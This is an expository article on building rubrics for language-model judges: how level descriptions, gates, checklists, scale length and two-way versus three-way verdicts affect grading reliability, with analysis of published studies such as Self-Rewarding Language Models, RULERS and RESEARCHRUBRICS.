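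Of the four criteria, relevance has the levels that are easiest to apply. Each lower level means more off-topic material, and the judge can point to the off-topic sentences, although it has to decide where "some" becomes "much". The levels for detail are harder to apply because the judge has to decide which details are "important" to tell whether any are missing. For all four criteria, the descriptions do not distinguish a 6 from an 8.

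### Four ways to build a scale

A single response can show how different ways of describing levels work. A user asks for three rivers that flow into the Black Sea, with one line about each. The assistant names the Danube, the Dnieper and the Volga and describes each neatly. The Volga flows into the Caspian Sea, so a third of the answer is wrong.

When each level has a description, the judge reads them all and picks the one that fits best. DeepSeek's rubric works this way, as does an older five-level prompt that *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reprints for comparison with its own. Level 1 of the older prompt is for vague or off-topic answers, and for those that repeat the question in their first sentence or draw on personal experience. Level 3 is for complete, helpful answers that do not sound like an AI assistant, but its examples also include personal experience,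 so a helpful answer with a personal anecdote fits both levels. The rivers answer fits level 1 because it is "not exactly what the user asked for". It arguably also fits level 4, which requires a clear and complete response but does not mention accuracy.

UltraFeedback's instruction-following scale gives a 3 out of 5 to a response that meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, and also to one that attends to both with slight deviations. If a prompt asks for the Nordic capitals in a comma-separated list, then a bulleted list of the capitals, a comma-separated list of Nordic lakes, and a list that is nearly right in both respects could all get a 3. A developer would fix each of these differently, and would have to read GPT-4's written rationale to know which fix to make. The scale also gives a 4 for "minor deviations" without separating minor from slight, so the nearly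 right list could get either score.

Yuan and colleagues used an additive rubric instead. The judge can award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the total is the score. If the judge decides each point independently, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of points but only six totals, and ten of the sets add up to 3. For example, a relevant answer that covers the question usefully in clumsy prose gets a 3, as does a relevant, clear and expert answer to a small part of the question.

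The wording of the additive rubric, however, suggests that a response must earn the points in order, because each point describes a better response than the last. If so, a 3 always means the same thing, but the rubric is then effectively a set of described levels. The second point is a problem whether or not the order matters. It goes to a response that covers much of the question but "does not completely resolve the query", so a judge who read it literally would withhold it from a complete answer. The rubric also never mentions factual accuracy, except perhaps as part of the expert knowledge required for the fifth point, so the rivers answer could lose only that point and still get a 4.

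Even so, the additive rubric did much better than the older prompt with described levels when Yuan and colleagues compared the two directly. The judge was a Llama 2 70B model that they had trained on 3,200 examples of good answers but not on grading. With the additive rubric, its scores put 65.1% of response pairs in the same order as human rankings did, compared with 26.6% with the described levels. The rank correlation with human rankings was 0.25 for the additive rubric and −0.18 for the described levels, so the older prompt's scores tended slightly to reverse the human order.

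Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of a multiple-choice decision, which the model could not easily break down into separate judgments. That may be right, but the two prompts also differ in wording. The older prompt penalizes personal experience, which may have lowered the scores of good responses because people wrote the responses in the test set. The researchers also tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best. The comparison covers one model from 2023, and training also affected its accuracy. After training on 1,630 examples of grading, its accuracy with the additive rubric rose from 65.1% to 78.7%.

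A gate is a rule that caps the score when a response has a particular serious fault. The judge scores the response as usual, then checks for the fault. If it finds the fault, it reports the lower of the score and the cap. If a factual error capped the additive score at 2, the rivers answer would fall from 4 to 2. A gate can also keep an average from hiding a useless response. For example, the overall score could be capped at 4 out of 10 whenever usefulness is below 4.

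Gates have two drawbacks. They remove distinctions between answers that would otherwise score above the cap, so an equally polished answer with three wrong rivers would also get a 2. They also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. If the judge mistakenly counted the Dnieper as a wrong river, a perfect answer would drop from 5 to 2. A gate therefore works best for faults that the judge can detect reliably, such as a program that does not run, and less well for factual errors that it has to detect from memory.

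Some rubrics contain an unlabeled gate. In the older prompt, a complete and helpful answer that reads like a blog post cannot score above 3. The additive rubric has the same limit if the judge awards its points only in order, since the fourth point requires an AI assistant's perspective. Developers who reuse either rubric also adopt this style preference.

### Instruction following, rewritten

DeepSeek's instruction-following criterion can pass the four tests if it separates the task from the requirements attached to it. The task is the kind of thing the user asked for, on the subject they asked about. The requirements are the explicit limits on it, such as number, length, format or language. If the user asked for several items or for the whole of something, completeness is one of the requirements. The judge lists the task and the requirements first, and then chooses a level:

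| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 4 | Does the task and meets every requirement |
| 3 | Does the task and meets at least half of the requirements, but not all |
| 2 | Does the task but meets fewer than half of the requirements |
| 1 | Does not do the task, whatever requirements it meets |

The judge reports a refusal separately and gives it no level. A factually wrong item still counts as an item, because accuracy is judged under usefulness and counting the error here too would penalise it twice.

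The overlong cover letter now gets a 2 because it is a letter but meets only one of four requirements, and the poem gets a 1. A response that gives one example when the user asked for three does the task but fails its only requirement, so it gets a 2, the second-lowest level. DeepSeek's example puts such a response at the second-highest level. The answer that lists the Nordic capitals as bullet points meets one of two requirements and gets a 3. The rivers answer gets a 4 for instruction following and loses marks for usefulness instead. The point bands and the note about a score of 6 are gone.

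The new version also has a weakness, because it counts all requirements equally. If the user who wanted three examples had also asked for English and for no bullet points, the response with one example would meet two of the three requirements and rise to a 3. The judge could mark some requirements as essential, but judges may disagree about which ones are. Even if the new version passes the tests on paper, only a trial with real judges could show whether it improves grades.

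### What graders do when no level fits

Graders sometimes give scores that fall between a rubric's printed levels. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays in Korean, six written by students and 24 by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total, and 47 of the 1,440 scores (about 3%) fell between two printed levels. The graders were people, so LLM judges may do this more or less often.

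Parts of the rubric almost force a grader to improvise:

- For sufficiency of evidence, the rubric describes a 5 (sufficient) and a 1 (present but insufficient). An essay with nearly enough evidence has no level, and neither does an essay with none.
- For appropriateness of evidence, a 3 means at least one unsuitable piece and a 1 means two or more. An essay with two unsuitable pieces fits both.
- For sentence construction, one level covers errors in 10–20% of sentences and the next covers 20–30%, so an essay at exactly 20% fits both.

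Park and Han do not list the 47 scores by criterion, but one can be inferred from their averages. On creative wording, a reader's mean for six essays by Llama 3.1 was 0.17, which means the reader gave one essay a 1, although the scale allows only 0, 5 and 10. These off-scale scores made little difference to the totals. Moving all 47 to the level below or the level above changed no group's average by more than 1.56 points, and the student essays still came last.

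Undefined words seem to have caused more trouble. The criterion for natural Korean phrasing gives 5 points for "appropriate" and 0 for "inappropriate". One reader gave the student essays an average of 2.50 and each model's essays an average between 3.33 and 4.17. Another gave the student essays an average of 4.17 and no model more than 0.83. Park and Han measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that is due to the essays rather than the readers. For the average of the three readers' scores, it was 0.821 on the total but only 0.231 on natural phrasing. The readers also had to guess whether a student or a model had written each essay, and those guesses may have influenced how they judged the phrasing.

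Graders can still disagree about levels defined by counts if they disagree about what to count. The levels for creative wording are no instances, one instance, and two or more, which leave no gaps or overlap. Agreement was still only 0.361, probably because readers had to decide for themselves what was creative.

The levels for spelling and standard usage are much more concrete. An essay gets 10 points if its errors are below 1% of the word count, 5 if they are below 3%, and 0 otherwise. These levels pass all four tests, but all 72 ratings of model essays were at the maximum, so the criterion could not separate one model from another. Together with the criterion for suitable register, it accounted for 44.7% of the models' 18.35-point lead over students. A developer who adapts a school rubric for AI assistants may need to move the thresholds, even if the descriptions are clear.

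LLM judges also give scores that their rubric doesn't include. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reuses the additive rubric to train a Llama 3 8B model to judge its own answers. After training, the judge often gave 4.5, 4.75 or 4.9, although the prompt called for whole numbers. Adding whole points can't produce these scores, so the judge wasn't following the rubric's procedure when it gave them. The fractional scores did help distinguish good responses from one another.

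### Removing the levels, then the answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested whether level descriptions matter by removing them when grading twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three settings of reasoning effort. They graded six sets of answers written by the same models, a set of official answers, and a blank set. Every judge graded each answer once with the full marking scheme, once with only the official answer, and once with neither.

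| What the judge received | Agreement between judges | Spread between the six writers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Agreement is again measured by an intraclass correlation, this time for a single judge. The last column shows the median over the five questions on which the writers' scores clearly differed, with the full marking scheme as the baseline.

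Deleting the criteria and levels therefore made no measurable difference as long as the judges had the official answer. Without that answer, agreement fell sharply and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The spread between writers did not shrink on a mathematics question and one civics question, where a judge could work out the answer for itself, but it fell to about a third of its original size on questions that a judge could only check against the official answer. Longer reasoning also began to keep judges closer to the original scores, which suggests that they were partly answering the question themselves.

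Lin's results do not show that level descriptions are unnecessary for grading assistants, because most prompts to an assistant have no official answer and Lin never tested the levels without one. The closest cases are three writing tasks for which the exam boards publish no answer. The six models' essay scores on these tasks differed by at most 4% of full marks under every condition, even with a scale of 26 levels. No human graded the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart. The lack of human grades also means that the agreement figures measure consistency, not correctness. With only twelve questions and one pass per condition, Lin could easily have missed small effects of the levels.

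When a question has a known answer, a developer should give it to the judge before writing more detailed descriptions of the levels. That would help with the rivers question but not with a request for a cover letter.

### Fixing one interpretation of the rubric

DeepSeek-GRM chooses new criteria and weights for each query, so the same written rubric can lead to different standards. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, propose the opposite. Their procedure, called RULERS, settles on one interpretation of the rubric before grading starts and applies it to every text. It has three stages:

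1. A language model turns the written rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under a few qualities, with rules for the evidence that each item needs. The checklist then stays the same for the whole task.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies word-for-word quotations as evidence. A program checks that the quotations really occur in the text. The marks for each quality are added up, divided by the maximum and converted to the rubric's scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, five items with marks of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 6/10 of the range, or a score of 4.
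3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have graded, converts these scores into a final grade on the human scale.

In one example, a student urges readers to join a programme that shipped livestock and aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave a 2 for stating a clear position and quoted the sentence that states it. It gave a 1 for spelling and grammar and quoted the misspelling "oppurtunity". The four qualities were scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final grade was 4, the same as the human grade. A student or teacher could use the quotations to dispute any of these marks, which would be much harder with only a number.

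Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a plain prompt scored 0.46 on the larger essay set and RULERS scored 0.71. Fitting the plain prompt's scores to the human scale, as RULERS does, raised its result to 0.54, so that step accounts for about a third of the gain.

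Some of the remaining gain may come from essay length rather than the checklist. In the worked example, the statistical model also receives the essay's length, whereas the plain prompt's adjustment used only its final score. The rubric doesn't include length, but longer student essays often get higher grades.

To see what each stage contributes, the researchers removed one at a time:

| Version | ASAP 2.0 (essays) | SummHF (summaries) | DREsS (essays) | WebNLG (texts from data) |
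|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| No fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| No quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| No matching to the spread of human grades | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Every removal lowered agreement on every dataset, so the fixed checklist and the quotations probably help, but the effects are small and uncertain. On the ASAP essays, each drop is smaller than the standard error of the reduced version's score. The clearest effect in the table, a fall from 0.61 to 0.50 on WebNLG, came from removing the match to human grades, which is unrelated to how the levels are described.

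These results seem to favour detailed checklists more than RAND's did. The 200 human-graded texts may partly explain the difference, since RAND had only synthetic examples for setting its weights. A developer without human grades may not get the same benefit.

A fixed interpretation may also be a poor one. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. For the summaries, every run produced 20 items, but the number that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.67 with a standard deviation of 7.23, which implies 20 items in one run and 7 and 8 in the others. Whichever version the developer fixed would apply to every response, so it makes sense to read the checklist and try it on a few graded examples before using it.

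## How many levels a criterion should have

DeepSeek-GRM's rubric uses a ten-point scale but describes only four levels for each criterion, so a response on the second-highest level can get a 6, a 7 or an 8 under the same description. The extra points are useful only if the judge can tell such responses apart. If it can't, the choice between a 7 and an 8 is noise and will differ between runs and between judges. That is the main argument for few levels. A short scale also needs fewer descriptions and has fewer boundaries between levels to dispute.

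The argument for many levels is that responses on the same level look identical in the results. Suppose a developer improves an assistant so that its typical answer rises from barely "useful" to almost "highly useful". On a three-level scale, nearly every answer may still be graded "useful", so the average would hardly change. People who evaluate search engines face the same choice. According to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), relevance grades from 0 to 3 allow finer measures of a search engine's ranking than a label of relevant or not relevant. But assessors disagree about the grades, so they need more detailed guidelines and training.

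Adding levels to a rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge will use them. The effective number of levels, which reflects how often scores tie, can be much lower than the number in the rubric.

### Human raters

Psychologists have studied the question since the 1920s, mostly with questionnaires. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, which had from 2 to 11 points or 101 points. Only the ends of each scale had labels, "very poor" and "very good". Between one and three weeks later, 129 of the respondents filled in the questionnaire again. Some of the results were:

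| Points on the scale | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with a separate overall rating | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79.3 |

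Scales with two, three or four points did worst, and adding points beyond about seven helped little. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and see less justification for the popular five-point scale. Their case against five points is weak, though, because that scale did not differ significantly from any longer one in reliability or validity. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, suggest four to seven points and warn that offering more options than people can tell apart is likely to add measurement error.

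Only some of this applies to language models. Very short scales work poorly partly because a two-point scale gives the same score to quite different experiences, whoever does the rating. The upper limit is more specific to people. Preston and Colman connect it with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can distinguish only about seven magnitudes of a single quality. There is no particular reason to expect a language model to have the same limit, and its own could be higher or lower.

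The tasks also differ, since Preston and Colman's respondents reported their own experience on scales without level descriptions, while an LLM judge applies written descriptions to someone else's text. Repeating the test is less informative for a model because a judge with fixed settings may return the same score every time on a scale of any length, even if it is poor at distinguishing between responses.

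### Changing the range of numbers

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model ratings on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. It used 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which cover sentence similarity (STS-B), toxicity (ToxiGen), moral choices (MoralChoice), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), summaries (SummEval) and assistant answers (MT-Bench). Twelve graduate students rated all 150 items on all three scales, with about a week or more between scales. Six models rated the same items on the same scales without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

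For each item, the researchers compared the average human score with the average model score. They used an intraclass correlation (ICC) that is lower when one group scores consistently more harshly than the other, as well as when the two rank items differently.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average distance, as a share of the scale | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the model panel |
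|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement overall. This isn't evidence for having few levels, because the experiment tested the range of the numbers, and raters could use fractions on every scale. The MT-Bench prompt allowed one decimal place, so its 0–5 scale had 51 possible scores, compared with 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10. Agreement also falls from 0–5 to 0–10 and then mostly recovers at 0–100, which fits neither the argument for few levels nor the argument for many.

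The dip at 0–10 may come more from the human raters than from the models. The model panel was most reliable on that scale, and the human panel least. The drop in human reliability was concentrated among the six men, who scored 0.836 on 0–10 compared with 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100. The six women stayed between 0.920 and 0.933. A few raters who used one scale differently could therefore account for much of the result. An ICC of 0.853 from 150 items also has a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89, although the comparison between scales is somewhat more precise because each scale used the same items.

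The best range also depended on the task:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral choices) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (assistant answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

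MT-Bench is the closest of these to grading an assistant, and 0–10 did best on it despite being the weakest scale overall. MT-Bench had only 25 items, though, so that difference could easily be chance. The 0–5 scale was best or joint best for four of the six judges, while Gemini and Mistral agreed with people most on 0–100. When the researchers reran Llama and Gemini at four levels of randomness, 0–5 came first in five of the eight runs and tied for first in another.

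The range affects a single judge's scores on open-ended tasks. In a separate test on the full benchmarks, Li and colleagues checked whether each model gave the same items equivalent scores on the three scales. If the range made no difference, the ICC would be close to 1. It averaged 0.958 for the moral choices but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.479. A developer therefore can't convert MT-Bench scores from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale by doubling them.

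The models also agreed with one another less on open-ended tasks than the pooled figures suggest. On the 0–5 scale, the model panel's reliability was 0.944 across all 150 items, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. The human panel reached 0.899 and 0.930 on those two benchmarks. It had twice as many members, which raises reliability, but a panel of six people would still reach about 0.82 and 0.87.

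Pooling has this effect because an ICC weighs disagreement between raters against the spread between items. A mixture of hateful and harmless sentences, or of matching and unrelated ones, has a very wide spread, so disagreements look small beside it. Answers to the same kind of question are often much closer in quality. The average model and human scores differed by no more than 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on STS-B, yet the ICC was 0.517 on MT-Bench and 0.905 on STS-B. A panel of judges can thus give roughly the right scores and still be poor at telling which answers are better. Developers who report reliability should do so separately for each kind of task.

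### Changing the number of levels

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared shorter scales with longer ones. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated more than 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity. Two of the scales had seven levels (1 to 7 and −3 to 3), and two were much finer (0 to 100 in whole numbers and 0 to 1 in decimals). The researchers converted all the scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. The average error was 0.44 points with the finer scales and 0.55 with the seven-level ones, even though the people had used the 1–7 scale.

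Some of that advantage comes from the measure itself. An average of ten ratings often falls between two whole numbers, and a judge with seven levels can't give a 4.4. If the judges' other errors follow a normal distribution, rounding alone would produce about half of the gap. Another problem was specific to the −3 to 3 scale, where judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that judges take zero to mean "neutral" instead of the middle of the scale. The results are therefore only mild evidence for long scales, but they count against the idea that extra levels always make a judge less accurate. The choice of judge model mattered more than the choice of scale.

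Evidence from search also supports using more levels. A judge that ranks a list of documents together usually does better than one that scores each document alone. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that this gap shrinks when the scoring scale has enough levels. For many combinations of model and dataset, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) came to favour a shorter scale while building *PersistBench*, a test of whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user. They tried rubrics with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples, using DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast as judges:

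| Points | All three judges gave the same score | Spread between judges, adjusted for the length of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

The five-point scale was chosen because it did best on both measures. But identical scores are almost bound to be rarer on a longer scale, because a disagreement of the same size is more likely to cross a boundary between points. The adjusted spread is a fairer measure, and it doesn't rise steadily as the scale gets longer, since ten points did better than six. In identical scores, five points led seven by only two samples, 12 against 10. The test included no scale shorter than five points, and it measured whether judges agreed with one another, not whether they were right.

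For the headline results, the team counts any score of 3 or more out of 5 as a failure, so five levels become two and only the boundary between 2 and 3 affects the result. To grade whether the assistant made good use of relevant memories, they used three levels because finer distinctions had been hard to validate in a pilot.

The most specific evidence that a judge can't use ten levels comes from *ELITR-Bench* (Thonet et al., 2025), a test of assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. GPT-4 graded 390 answers from 1 to 10, using a written rubric and the correct answers, and one of the researchers graded them with the same rubric. The team grouped the answers by the researcher's score and averaged GPT-4's scores within each group. The averages fell into three clusters, for answers the researcher had scored 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so GPT-4 gave about the same average score to answers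 the researcher rated 6 as to those rated 10. Crowd workers' scores rose more evenly with the researcher's.

That comparison favours the crowd workers, because each of their scores averaged ten people's ratings while GPT-4 graded each answer once. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the average of ten GPT-4 runs might also have looked smoother. GPT-4's scores still had a correlation of 0.82 with the researcher's. The judge was also a model from June 2023. Thonet and colleagues conclude that it could distinguish only three levels of quality, but the evidence better fits the more cautious wording in their abstract, that its ability to go beyond three "may be limited".

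Even so, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites the finding as its reason for using a 0–2 scale to judge three systems that answer questions across several meetings. But a judge with three levels won't necessarily draw its boundaries where GPT-4's clusters were. The paper's judge and its one human rater agreed on the best system but ranked the other two differently. The results don't show whether more levels would have helped.

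These experiments do not identify a best number of levels. None of them had the same judge grade assistant responses on scales of different lengths, such as three, five and ten levels, with a description for each level, and then compared the grades with human ones. Four or five levels seem a reasonable start, mainly because a developer can still write a distinct description for each. To see whether more would help, a developer can run a small trial in which the judge grades the same responses on a short and a long scale, and people pick the better response in pairs that tied on the short one. If the long scale agrees with people on only about half of those pairs, it orders them no better than chance, and the extra levels don't help.

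### Two categories or three

The shortest scale is a yes-or-no item. It has one boundary and no middle level to define, and a developer can add up many such items to get a fine-grained total. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to provide strong evidence for using such items. It presents a test of AI research agents with 101 prompts and 2,593 human-written criteria, 20 to 43 per prompt. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge marks each criterion satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the total of the positive weights.

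Sharma and colleagues compared nine experts' grades for 303 reports from three agents with grades from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.545 with three categories (range 0.527 to 0.567) and 0.730 with two (range 0.717 to 0.760). They conclude that partial credit, the third category, adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart.

But the researchers produced the two-category results by relabelling every "partially satisfied" verdict as "not satisfied", not by asking the judges a yes-or-no question. Both sets of results come from the same verdicts, so the gap between them doesn't show whether judges grade better when they have only two options.

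Macro F1 tends to fall when categories are added, even if the judge is no worse. The F1 score for a category combines the judge's precision and recall on that category, measured against the expert's verdicts. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. With three categories, the middle one borders both of the others and picks up errors from each side, and its score makes up a third of the average. Random guessing also scores lower with more categories, about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three if the categories are equally common.

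An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how large the effect can be:

| Expert's verdict | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Partially satisfied (20) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Not satisfied (30) | 6 | 7 | 17 |

The F1 scores are 0.74 for "satisfied", 0.29 for "partially" and 0.61 for "not", so macro F1 is 0.55. Merging the last two categories turns 12 errors into matches and raises macro F1 to 0.73, with no change to the judge. Both macro F1 scores are almost exactly the averages from *RESEARCHRUBRICS*.

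Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, gives the opposite result, at 0.53 for the three categories and 0.46 for the two. That doesn't prove three categories are better, since this measure also depends on the number of categories.

A fair comparison would require the judge to grade the same responses twice, once with two options and once with three. The researchers could then merge the three-way verdicts into two and check both sets against the same expert yes-or-no answers. This would show whether a middle option makes the judge's main decision better or worse. They would also need a measure that doesn't depend on the scale, such as how often the total scores put two reports in the same order as an expert who read both. Partial credit is worthwhile if it increases this agreement with the expert.

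Rao and Callison-Burch warn against a similar mistake with CHARM-100, their set of chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on the four ordinal ones. But the judge was within one level on 85% to 93% of the ordinal labels, and naturalness, an ordinal criterion, had the highest kappa. They decline to rank the types of criteria because the set has only one yes-or-no criterion and the two types require different versions of kappa.

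The *RESEARCHRUBRICS* data show that dropping partial credit can leave the order of systems unchanged. Google's agent scored 0.677 with partial credit and 0.615 without, OpenAI's 0.664 and 0.597, and Perplexity's 0.566 and 0.487. Each prompt has about 26 criteria, so the total can vary a good deal even if each criterion has only two outcomes.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples raised it by 1 to 4 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, about as much as using two categories appeared to raise it. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions drifted from the original meaning.

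### When a yes-or-no list can replace a graded criterion

A rubric writer can turn any graded criterion into yes-or-no questions about its boundaries. A four-level scale for usefulness has three boundaries, so a judge could answer whether the response is at least slightly useful, at least mostly useful, and fully useful. Consistent answers carry the same information as one grade. The judge still has to decide what "mostly useful" means, so splitting the grade this way doesn't make the task easier.

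A checklist can make grading easier when its items are separate parts of the response. For example, a user might ask for a packing list for a winter trip with a baby, in no more than 15 items, sorted by bag. A judge can check the length, the sorting and the presence of baby supplies one by one, and the number of requirements met closely measures instruction following. A checklist also suits level of detail when an expert can say beforehand which facts an answer needs, because each lost point can then be traced to a missing fact. An item such as "names three side effects" is better split into three, so that an answer with two of them gets partial credit without a middle category.

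The replacement works less well for qualities that are a matter of degree. Suppose a user wants inflation explained to a ten-year-old. Items could check that the answer defines the word, gives an everyday example and avoids jargon. Two answers might pass all three even though a child would find one much easier to follow. More items could cover sentence length or vocabulary, but these are only signs of clarity, and an answer can have all of them and still be confusing. Naturalness and the right amount of detail raise the same problem because they depend on how the whole response fits together.

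Lists also handle the seriousness of a fault badly. A response fails an item for factual errors whether it gives a wrong publication year or a dangerous dose of medicine. Weights help only if whoever wrote the list foresaw the particular error. When the same general items apply to every prompt, a capable assistant may pass nearly all of them, so the scores don't separate its better answers from its worse ones.

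Sometimes the judge lacks the information to assess an item. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets the judge report this, and the developer chooses whether to leave the item out or give it no credit, partial credit or a fail.

For an assistant, it therefore makes sense to use a list for explicit instructions and known facts, and graded levels for usefulness and for how well the amount of detail fits the request. Relevance could be graded with either a list or levels. A judge can easily detect any off-topic material, but one off-topic sentence deserves a different score from three off-topic paragraphs.

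## How a judge turns a response into a level

Whether a rubric uses a checklist or graded levels, the judge finishes by writing a score, and it writes the score in the same way as any other text. A language model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits (l) into probabilities:

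probability of token i = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, which the developer sets. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the judge may write hundreds of tokens before the score. At the score's position, nearly all of the probability normally falls on the permitted scores. Rescaling those probabilities to add up to 1 gives the score distribution.

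Suppose a judge grades two answers for usefulness from 1 to 5, with these distributions at a temperature of 1:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Answer B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the software always picks the most likely score (a temperature of 0), both answers get a 4, although the judge's probabilities clearly favour B. If it samples a score at random from each distribution, B scores higher 59% of the time, the answers tie 29% of the time, and A scores higher 11% of the time. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely scores, so at 0.5, A's chance of a 4 rises from 45% to 59%.

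The first method loses information because many different distributions have the same most likely score, as *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally. Using the mean of the distribution as the score keeps more of that information, and Liu, James and colleagues found in *JudgeMoE* (2026) that such scores usually do better.

Writing an explanation before scoring can narrow a judge's distribution over scores. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation first. On RewardBench, the distribution's standard deviation averaged about 0.8 points without the explanation and 0.3 with it. The narrower distribution gives the probabilities after one explanation, and a different explanation of the same response might have led to another score, so it doesn't mean the grade is more likely to be right. To see the full uncertainty, a developer would have to run the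 judge several times and let the explanations vary.

The explanations did not clearly improve the most likely score either. With them, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, but the accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.2% to 69.6%. Both models date from 2024 and wrote only brief explanations, so the result may not hold for judges that reason at length.

Even the full distribution may leave out information the model has computed about a response. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 while they graded summaries. The researchers trained small statistical models, called probes, to predict expert ratings from a few dozen features of that activity. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judge's own scores did. Training on expert ratings gave the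 probes an advantage, but they could not have succeeded unless the activity contained information about quality.

### Favourite numbers

Models favour certain numbers whatever they are grading, so their scores do not depend only on the rubric's level descriptions. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, connect this tendency with the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They had four small models score translations from 0 to 9 before and after that training. After training, the scores clustered around 8 for most language pairs, even though the distribution of human scores varied between pairs.

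The worst case was Gemma on English-to-German translations, where the correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. But training raised the correlation in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. A trained model is usually still the better judge because it follows instructions better.

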